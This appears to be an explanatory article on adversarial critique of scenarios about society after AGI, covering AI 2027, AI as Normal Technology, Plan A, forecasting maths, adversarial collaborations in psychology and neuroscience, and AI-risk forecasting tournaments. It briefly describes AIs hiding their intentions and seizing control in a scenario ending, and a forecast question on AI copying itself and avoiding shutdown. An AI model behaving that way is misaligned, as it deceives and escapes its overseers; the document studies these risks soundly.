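# Structured adversarial critique of scenarios about society after AGI

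## What scenarios of society after AGI claim, and why they are hard to test

In structured adversarial critique, people who doubt a claim, or who have been asked or paid to doubt it, attack it by a set procedure. Researchers have begun to use such procedures on written scenarios of society after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which deal with who works, who governs, who owns the machines and what happens to everyone else. Nobody can run an experiment on that society, and there is no historical example of it, so researchers have to rely on criticism for much of what they would learn from data in older fields. The procedures include joint projects between opponents, exercises that intelligence agencies teach their analysts, paid reviews and prediction markets. How much any of them can achieve depends on the kind of claim being criticised.

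### AGI, forecasts, scenarios and plans

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses nearly the same definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects his definition, along with several others, partly because it leaves out physical skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The systems it examined in 2025 fell short of that standard, notably in long-term memory, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, although they far outdid people at particular tasks.

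Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets now put AGI much earlier, but two people arguing about "when AGI comes" may still mean events decades apart.

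A forecast is a probability for a stated event, such as a 30% chance that AI does most legal work by 2035. A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go. A plan recommends a course of action. Each is open to different objections. A forecaster can be overconfident, and the events in a scenario might not follow from one another. But the fact that governments will probably ignore a plan is not an objection to it, unless the plan includes the claim that they would listen.

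Three works come up repeatedly. One is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells a story, with dated events, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and develops AI that surpasses people at every task. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, AIs with goals of their own take control, and in the "slowdown" ending, humans keep it. *AI 2027* disclaims any recommendation, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

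The Knight First Amendment Institute published the main rival account, *AI as Normal Technology* by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic and social effects to take decades because firms and institutions change slowly, however fast the technology improves. They offer the essay as a description, a prediction and a prescription, and try to describe the median outcome without giving probabilities.

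The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its six authors, four of whom co-wrote the earlier scenario, call it a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips under mutual inspection, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and his colleagues held a workshop on life after AGI on 14 July 2025 and scheduled another for that December. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said that no one had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected". He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Plan A appeared a year later. Whether it offers such a trajectory depends on how strictly one takes "plausible", because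 America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country follows its incentives. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed writing to both AI Futures scenarios, explains this in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

A field in this condition is pre-paradigmatic, meaning it has no shared theory, methods or standards of evidence yet. Researchers in such a field disagree even about the data. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who have since written a joint article with their opponents, say the two camps disagree about things anyone can observe today, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. They also doubt that people will necessarily recognize AGI once someone has built it.

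### Four kinds of claim

Near-term events are the easiest part of a scenario to check. The AI Futures Project described a stock market up 30% on the year in late 2026, a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, and $35 billion in annual revenue for OpenBrain. Anyone can quickly check the stock-market claim against share prices. The revenue claim is harder to check because OpenBrain doesn't stand for any particular company, so a checker must first decide which company's accounts to use. Forecasters handle this by writing rules in advance, and say that a question "resolves" when events settle its answer under those rules.

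If such claims proved accurate, that would only modestly support the rest of the story. The authors predicted 2025 and 2026 largely by extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They write that they are much less certain about later years, when AI begins to speed up AI research and those trends change.

Distant outcomes are states of the world years or decades away, such as the robot economy of the race ending, which hardly needs people, or the economy that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which more and more human work consists of controlling AI. There is evidence against a predicted outcome if it doesn't happen when expected, or if earlier events it depends on don't happen. But waiting may not be enough to test a scenario. In the race ending the AIs hide their intentions, and by 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty is over and most people believe the problem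 of controlling AI has gone away. Someone living through those years would see much the same things whether the scenario was right or AI had turned out well.

A causal claim has the form "if X happens, Y follows." In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country which hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that fast progress in the laboratory will not bring equally fast change outside it, and they cite electric power, which took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures. Historical cases can count against claims like these. So can evidence that one step in the mechanism fails, such as a cheap way to hide more chips or a large industry that reorganised itself around a new technology in two years. The claim as a whole is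 harder to test, because if the United States and China never sign a deal like Plan A, nobody will find out what it would have done.

Value judgements rank outcomes as better or worse. Around 2040 in Plan A, humans give AIs that they have good reason to trust the final say over the nuclear arsenal, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. Plan A presents this as part of things going well. A reader who values self-government above safety could accept every factual step and still call the outcome a defeat. No observation can refute either judgement, but an opponent can show that a judgement conflicts with others the same person holds, or that it depends on a factual mistake, such as the belief that humans could later take the power back.

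Sorting claims this way can help decision-makers. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values more than they need the experts to agree.

An invented claim shows how tightly the four kinds can pack together:

*Within ten years of AI doing almost all paid work more cheaply than people, citizens lose most of their influence over government, though every AI obeys its owners.*

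| Part of the claim | Kind | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI comes to do almost all paid work more cheaply than people | Near-term events, in its early stages | Wages and hiring hold up in occupations where AI has had years to undercut people |
| Ten years later, citizens have lost most of their influence | Distant outcome | Ten years pass and governments still change course, or fall, when voters turn on them |
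| Cheap AI labour brings the loss about, and obedient AI does not prevent it | Causal claim | States that depend little on their citizens' work and taxes, yet still answer to voters |
| The change is a loss, even for people who live well | Value judgement | No observation; perhaps an argument that influence matters only as a means to good treatment |

The causal part assumes that governments listen to people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government with obedient machines would need far fewer of each, and the machines would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. Norway is weak evidence against this view, since its state draws large revenues from oil and its voters still remove governments, but it also still depends on its citizens' work.

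Two people can reject the claim for very different reasons. One may think AI will stay too expensive for most jobs. The other may expect AI to take every job, but think that comfortable people without political power have lost nothing important. A debate over the claim as a whole would put them on the same side.

### Why detail persuades while lowering probability

Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. The chance of B given A equals the chance of both, divided by the chance of A:

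P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them, AI does almost all paid work more cheaply than people by 2045, and in 10 of those 40 futures, citizens then lose most of their influence. The chance that both happen is 10%, while the chance of the loss given cheap AI labour is 10/40, or 25%. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore end up arguing because one quotes the 10% and the other quotes the 25%. The 25% also doesn't show that cheap AI labour causes the loss, since a third factor, such as a weak legislature, might both let AI spread unchecked and let voters' influence decay.

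Every detail a writer adds to a scenario is one more thing that has to come true. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35% (0.9^10). The scenario as a whole will probably not happen, even though each step is likely.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it includes causes and particulars, because these make the outcome easier to picture. Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they tested for it among professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union during the following year. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group's average was more than three times the first's, although two events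 together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a break that the first had overlooked, but that would mean the first group's estimate was too low, so the two averages still cannot both be right.

Defenders of scenarios can fairly reply to the 35% figure that the steps of a good story are rarely independent. Suppose all ten steps depend on whether AI can take over AI research, which has a probability of 80%. Each step has a 99% chance if it can and a 54% chance if it can't. Each step taken alone still has a 90% chance, but the chance of all ten rises to about 72%. If success at one step makes another less likely, however, the total can fall below 35%. The reply also fails if the writer meant "90%, given that everything before it has happened", because those estimates already account for the correlation and the chance of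 all ten is still 35%.

Anyone can lower a scenario's calculated probability by splitting it into more steps, and any real stretch of history, described in enough detail, would have looked very improbable beforehand. A low probability for one exact path therefore counts against a scenario only in comparison with a rival described at the same level of detail. The outcome may still be likely, because other paths could lead to it. For example, citizens could lose their influence in ways that the invented claim leaves out.

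Many scenario writers say they are not trying to describe likely futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures to help officials test the assumptions in their policies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, offers five scenarios that vary in how fast AI progresses and how few developers control it. Sarma and colleagues compare this approach to military planning, in which officers prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that concrete scenario forecasting makes sense only to people who already hold a worldview opposed to their own, because human choices could lead to radically different futures.

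If a scenario is defended as useful whether or not it comes true, its failure to come true can never count against it, and a critic has to ask instead whether it led anyone to prepare better. *AI 2027* can use this defence only in part, because accuracy is its stated goal. It also argues that writing out a complete picture revealed questions that had been missed.

### Keeping score

When a question does resolve, forecasters can grade their answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. A single score is little evidence of skill, because even a good forecaster who says 80%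 should be wrong one time in five. An average over many questions is more informative.

No forecasts about society after AGI have resolved yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting even AGI's arrival, which comes before any of its effects on politics. Critics can score people on near-term questions in the meantime, but they then have to argue that skill at those questions carries over to longer-term ones.

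### What would count as a result

A method of criticism can succeed in four ways: opponents move closer to agreement, forecasts become more accurate, someone finds and corrects errors, or the parties better understand what they disagree about and why. A method can easily achieve one of these without the others.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability that AI will handle most customer-service calls in the United States by the end of 2030. Ana says 80% and Ben says 30%. After they spend a day together, Ben also says 80%, because Ana is the better talker. At the end of 2030, people still answer most of the calls. By moving to Ana's forecast, Ben worsened the pair's average Brier score from 0.365 to 0.64.

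Now suppose that instead of talking, they each study call-centre records. Ana comes down to 60% and Ben to 10%. They are still 50 points apart, but their average score improves to 0.185. An organiser who measured success by agreement would record a success in the first case and no effect in the second.

Correcting errors can leave both agreement and accuracy unchanged. A reader commenting on the announcement of Plan A pointed out a footnote that said world output grew by "200x orders of magnitude", evidently a slip for 200-fold. The two figures differ enormously, but fixing the error would not change anyone's mind about a treaty with China. Other errors matter more, so the number of corrections is a poor measure of what a review achieved.

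A better map is the hardest of the four to score, but people can recognise one. At Duvenaud's first workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes drew on joint work with Allan Dafoe to argue that technological competition can push states to strip protections from their own citizens. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, responded with a model from evolutionary game theory in which an equilibrium can preserve citizens' welfare under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. Neither speaker had to concede for the audience to learn that part of the disagreement depends on how many states are competing, which a later study could examine.

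People can also argue at length in good faith without producing such a map. Alexander wrote a long reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, expressing surprise that the paper barely discussed AI that improves itself, on which much of his own view depends. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that this question was not decisive for them, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the machine and can't be removed by improving its design.

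## Adversarial collaboration in the sciences

Alexander, Narayanan and Kapoor each chose which of the other side's points to answer, as people do in most published disputes. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design and report a test or inquiry, so both sides must address the same question. Psychologists developed the method, mostly for disputes narrow enough to test in a laboratory or survey.

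### Origin and protocol

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to the method after he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, failed to settle a disagreement about the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. As he recalled in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when her test of his theory went against him. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit" of seeing an unwelcome result.

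Kahneman's explanation is that people normally reason forward, from a theory to what it implies. Reconciling a theory with a result that seems to contradict it takes an extra assumption, which is hard to find before the experiment, so it is easier to concede that the test is fair. Once the result is in, a person can work backward from it and quickly find the assumption. Someone who goes back on an agreed test may therefore be sincere.

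He still preferred joint work to what he called "angry science", the usual sequence of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which critics attack the weakest argument they can find and hardly anyone concedes anything. He considered such exchanges a waste of effort, but the psychologist Lee Jussim strongly disagrees in *Adversarial Collaborations*.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol for adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (2001) and presented the method as new. Four months later they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001), because Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used much the same method in 1988 in a dispute about goal-setting.

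The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since turned the method into a programme, the Adversarial Collaboration Project, for policy-relevant disputes where both sides have become entrenched. Many researchers now preregister their studies, filing the plan publicly before collecting data. *Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello et al., 2022) argues that preregistration doesn't stop researchers from choosing definitions that protect their own theories. An opponent who helps design the study can object to a definition before anyone uses it.

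The 2001 protocol and Clark's advice in slides for the American Society for Nutrition (2022) combine into roughly this sequence:

1. The two sides write down the disagreement and both positions, and revise the text until everyone accepts it. Each side therefore has to describe its opponent's view in terms the opponent would endorse. This step comes from Clark.
2. They design a first study together, looking for results that would change their minds at least a little.
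3. Each side records what it expects and how it would interpret a result that went against it. An arbiter whom both sides trust keeps the record.
4. The arbiter controls the data, often collects it, and settles disputes over design.
5. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. After seeing the results, each side may propose one more.
6. Everyone signs a single article. Where they still disagree, the sides write separate discussions of a fixed length. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.

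Kahneman remarked that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain an unwelcome result. The additional studies let them test those explanations.

Adversarial collaborators have to agree on what evidence would settle their dispute, while debaters try to win over an audience and need no such agreement. One scholar quoted by Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, said that the collaborators "had to all agree up front what a good project looked like". In an exchange of articles, each side picks its own data. A peer reviewer usually comments on a finished study by someone else and isn't named as an author. Adversarial collaborators also hold the views they defend, unlike a devil's advocate, who argues a view on assignment.

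### Results that neither side predicted

Kahneman's dispute with Ralph Hertwig was about the conjunction fallacy, the mistake that the forecasters in Istanbul made. In its best-known demonstration, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about discrimination. Most then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

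Hertwig suspected that the word "and" was causing the fallacy. Some people may have read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, which is what "friends and colleagues" means in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which makes that reading unlikely, and predicted that the fallacy would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the fallacy would remain. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data.

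Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. A group committed the conjunction fallacy if its average estimate for a combined description was clearly higher than another group's average for bank tellers alone.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one extra category to estimate | Experiment 2: no extra category | Experiment 3: five extra categories, ranked first |
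|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman's position. The team suspected that the extra category (high school teachers) had influenced the answers, so Hertwig proposed a second experiment without it. There his wording removed the fallacy, as he had predicted. Kahneman then added five extra categories in his own additional study, and the fallacy came back. Nobody had expected the new wording to matter in only one of the set-ups.

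Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the fallacy. Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people overcome the mental shortcut he blamed for it. They still disagreed about why, and Mellers and colleagues wrote that such a project should be judged by its surprises and the new hypotheses it yields, even if the two sides don't reach agreement. The findings have held up only partly. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one replication, from 2021. The replication found the fallacy again with Linda, but not with a second character from the original study, and it found no support for the idea that ambiguity causes the fallacy.

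The Cogitate Consortium applied the method to a much larger dispute, about how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely in a sudden burst called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this burst. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and its supporters place that network mainly at the back of the brain.

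*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for testing the two theories. Supporters of both theories endorsed the predictions, and the team specified beforehand which outcomes would support, challenge or refute each theory. Six laboratories with no stake in either theory were to run the experiments.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported on 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The laboratories measured blood flow in the brain in 120 of them, magnetic fields outside the head in 102, and electrical activity through electrodes inside the skull in 34.

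The varying durations mattered because the theories disagree about what happens while a picture stays on the screen. Integrated information theory predicts that activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture does, and that regions there stay synchronised. Workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears, goes quiet, and ignites again when the picture disappears.

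Activity in parts of the back of the brain did last as long as the picture was shown, but the sustained synchronisation was missing, and the second ignition was mostly missing too. Software could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrode recordings from the back of the brain, and about 70% using those from the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal recordings showed hardly any trace of which way a face was turned.

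Leading supporters of both theories, including Stanislas Dehaene for the workspace and Giulio Tononi for integrated information, signed an article stating that the results substantially challenge key tenets of both. This concession was real but limited, because the experiments tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change the location and keep the theory's mathematical or computational core.

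The wider argument became bitter. In 2023, the year the consortium first presented results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, which a commentary in PsyPost describes as a particularly low point. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), the consortium declined to give a verdict, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The paper also argues that insensitive instruments cannot explain the missing second ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared.

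Kahneman was at least partly right when he predicted that the theorists would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a new round of tests, this time with monkeys and mice, which supporters of both theories have joined. The clearest admission of defeat came from Christof Koch, a supporter of integrated information theory, over a side bet. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, and Nautilus reports that Cogitate's results supported his concession.

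### Agreement on the numbers, but not on what they mean

Political psychologists have argued for decades over whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals, whether both sides are equally rigid, or whether the extremes are more rigid than the centre. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) brought together supporters of all three positions in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. They listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and removed every one that any of them considered flawed, biased or irrelevant. The only one left was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

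In two preregistered studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each one, and rated it again. The statements came in opposing pairs, such as one crediting Democratic presidents with a stronger national economy and another crediting Republican governors with stronger state economies. The team had used a pretest on about 2,000 other people to help choose pairs and sources that favoured neither side. A moderator who had not led research for any of the three positions did the analysis.

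In the first study, liberals moved an average of 20.4 points towards the evidence, and conservatives moved 17.7. In the second, liberals moved 14.7 points and conservatives moved 12.8. With both studies combined, people one standard deviation further to the right moved about one point less on a scale from −100 to 100. People one standard deviation more extreme, in either direction, moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

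All seven collaborators agreed that moderates were the least rigid, that any especially rigid group was on the right, particularly the far right, and that the differences were too small to be of much practical use. They did not agree on which side had won. They had deliberately set no minimum size for an effect to count, because any cut-off seemed arbitrary and earlier research offered no suitable one. This let people who expected conservatives to be more rigid point to the direction of the results, while those who expected no difference could point to how small the differences were. Even an arbitrary cut-off would have been better than none, because both sides would at least have known in advance what they were agreeing to.

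The strict selection of measures also lets researchers whose evidence came from the other 43 accept the result without changing their views. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions would almost certainly give different results.

### How often minds change

Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 of the projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave complicated answers. None said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and none rated the work below their usual standard.

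These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a project, and Isch and colleagues relied on participants' own reports instead of measuring their beliefs before and after. *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) is much more critical, arguing that the few existing projects fail to overcome human biases and often end by agreeing only that more research is needed. It suggests using AI to help declare winners.

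*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, published by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, describes a collaboration in which AI had a more modest role. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Two camps of researchers disagreed about whether the overestimate grows when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the participants' own community. Language models extracted each camp's claims from the debate, helped identify the central disagreements and drafted experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities.

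People did overestimate more when the group was a minority in both places, and the camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged once they saw the data. That is a better result than most collaborations produce. But Mellers and colleagues did not compare it with a collaboration that had no AI, and the question was unusually easy to settle because the camps disagreed about whether one measurable effect existed.

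Kahneman spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, who admired expert intuition as much as Kahneman distrusted it. They agreed on three conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust, without running a decisive experiment. Their basic attitudes didn't change, and they still found different kinds of mistake funny. Their collaboration may be the more useful precedent for people who argue about society after AGI, since they can't run experiments on it.

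### Writing a test for the example claim

These cases suggest what a decisive test needs. The rival theories must predict different results for something people can observe, as Hertwig and Kahneman did for the phrase "and are". The result must come soon; the 2001 protocol sets deadlines because delay breeds discord. Both sides must also accept beforehand that the test is fair and say what each result would mean. The rigidity project did not fully specify what each result would mean.

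Suppose Mara believes the example claim, that citizens lose most of their influence within ten years of obedient AI undercutting people in almost all paid work, and Tom doubts it. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* warns that the method is likely to work less well on disputes about values, so they leave aside whether the loss would be bad.

Mara and Tom can write a direct test in an afternoon. Ten years after AI becomes cheaper than people in 95% of paid work, they will count how often governments that lose elections leave office, and how often the law changes when a large majority wants it to. Mara predicts that at least one of these rates will have halved, and Tom predicts that neither will. Both accept the measure and the threshold, but the ten years have not begun, and neither knows when they will.

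To get an answer this year, Mara and Tom could study countries with oil. Oil gives some governments an income that hardly depends on their citizens' work, so the two could check whether voters lost power in the decade after oil money started to flow. But they might not accept the result. If voters kept their power, Mara can reply that those governments still needed soldiers, police and clerks. If voters lost it, Tom can reply that oil usually belongs to the state, while thousands of competing firms might own the AI. Both replies are reasonable, because no government has had an obedient machine workforce.

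The protocol tells them to write such replies down first, and doing so shows how little the test is worth to Mara. She is 60% confident in the claim. She thinks there is a 40% chance of finding that voters kept their power if the claim is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. After that finding, her confidence should be

0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 55%.

If she had put the first chance at 10%, the same finding would have lowered her estimate to about 23%. But she can't honestly say 10%, because she doesn't think oil states are much like a society run on AI labour.

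They could also watch whether legislators stop listening to the associations that represent occupations AI takes over in the next three years. The data would arrive soon and both might trust it, but it would not help decide between their views, because Mara and Tom both expect those associations to lose influence. Tom expects this because a shrinking profession has fewer members and less money for lobbying, whatever happens to the power of voters in general.

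## Adversarial collaboration on the long-term risks of AI

People who argue about whether AI could wipe out humanity disagree mainly about events decades away, and evidence that arrives sooner may mean little to one of the sides. The opposing camps have still tried to work together, first in a forecasting tournament in 2022 and then in a smaller project in 2023. In 2025, two groups that had published rival scenarios wrote a joint article.

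### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or threats to human survival in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had made accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

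The organisers wanted to see whether arguments would change anyone's forecasts, so they had the experts and superforecasters work in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team also read another team's arguments. A reward for accuracy gives people little incentive on a question about 2100, so the organisers also rewarded persuasive arguments.

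Hardly any of the AI experts and superforecasters were persuaded to change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's people within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every threat, but the difference was largest for AI.

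The tournament was a weaker test of persuasion than its name suggests. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later recalled that they had already been working for months when the groups met, and that by then the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum. Also, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common.

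The exact figures may also depend on the format in which people answered. In a related survey of the public, the organisers found that estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. The effect is probably smaller among people who work with probabilities every week, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

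### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

Critics doubted that the tournament's participants had engaged properly with one another. After the institute published the results in July 2023, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. By then the institute had run an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in April and May, with fewer people and more supervision. The full report appeared in March 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

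The organisers picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. For the other side, they wanted 11 people who would probably put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended the first candidates. The organisers then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

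The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges became combative.

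| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Raised their estimate | 5, plus 1 who corrected a typing error | 0 |
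| Lowered their estimate | 4 | 6 |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' arguments seem to have had little effect. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three credited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared. The fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the sixth gave no reason.

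The effect of policy is surprising because members of this group had often predicted that particular new policies would barely change their estimates. People may not know what would change their minds, which is a problem for any method that relies on asking them.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that the participants had engaged too little, were badly chosen or did not understand the opposing arguments.

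To check this, they asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' summary of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly identified the concerned participants' arguments about fast progress, incentives for AI companies to be careless, and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals and values people intend).

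The sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out an important argument, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out. The concerned group's own list began with the argument that human survival would require many things to go *right*. Rosenberg and colleagues also themselves judged how closely the lists matched. A stricter test would have asked outsiders to tell people's statements of their own views from their opponents' imitations.

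Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against this first explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion, but "moderate" seems more accurate.

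Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, was more definite in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thought the researchers could reject the explanation, though he accepted that readers might disagree. The groups had not come together after 50 to 100 hours, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have changed that. There is also no evidence that 1,000 hours would fail, because nobody has tried it.

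### Whether the years to 2030 would settle it

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things in the near future. If so, their views on 2100 should converge as those expectations proved right or wrong. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on 33 of the most promising, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030.

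The groups did disagree about some of these events. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%. This was one of the best questions in the project, as measured by how well a question reduces disagreement. But learning its answer would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 points by only about 1.2 points.

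This is partly because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic who says 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later say 1% or more, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. Sceptics this confident must therefore think they are unlikely to change their minds much, though they could be wrong about their own future views, as some of the concerned participants were about policy.

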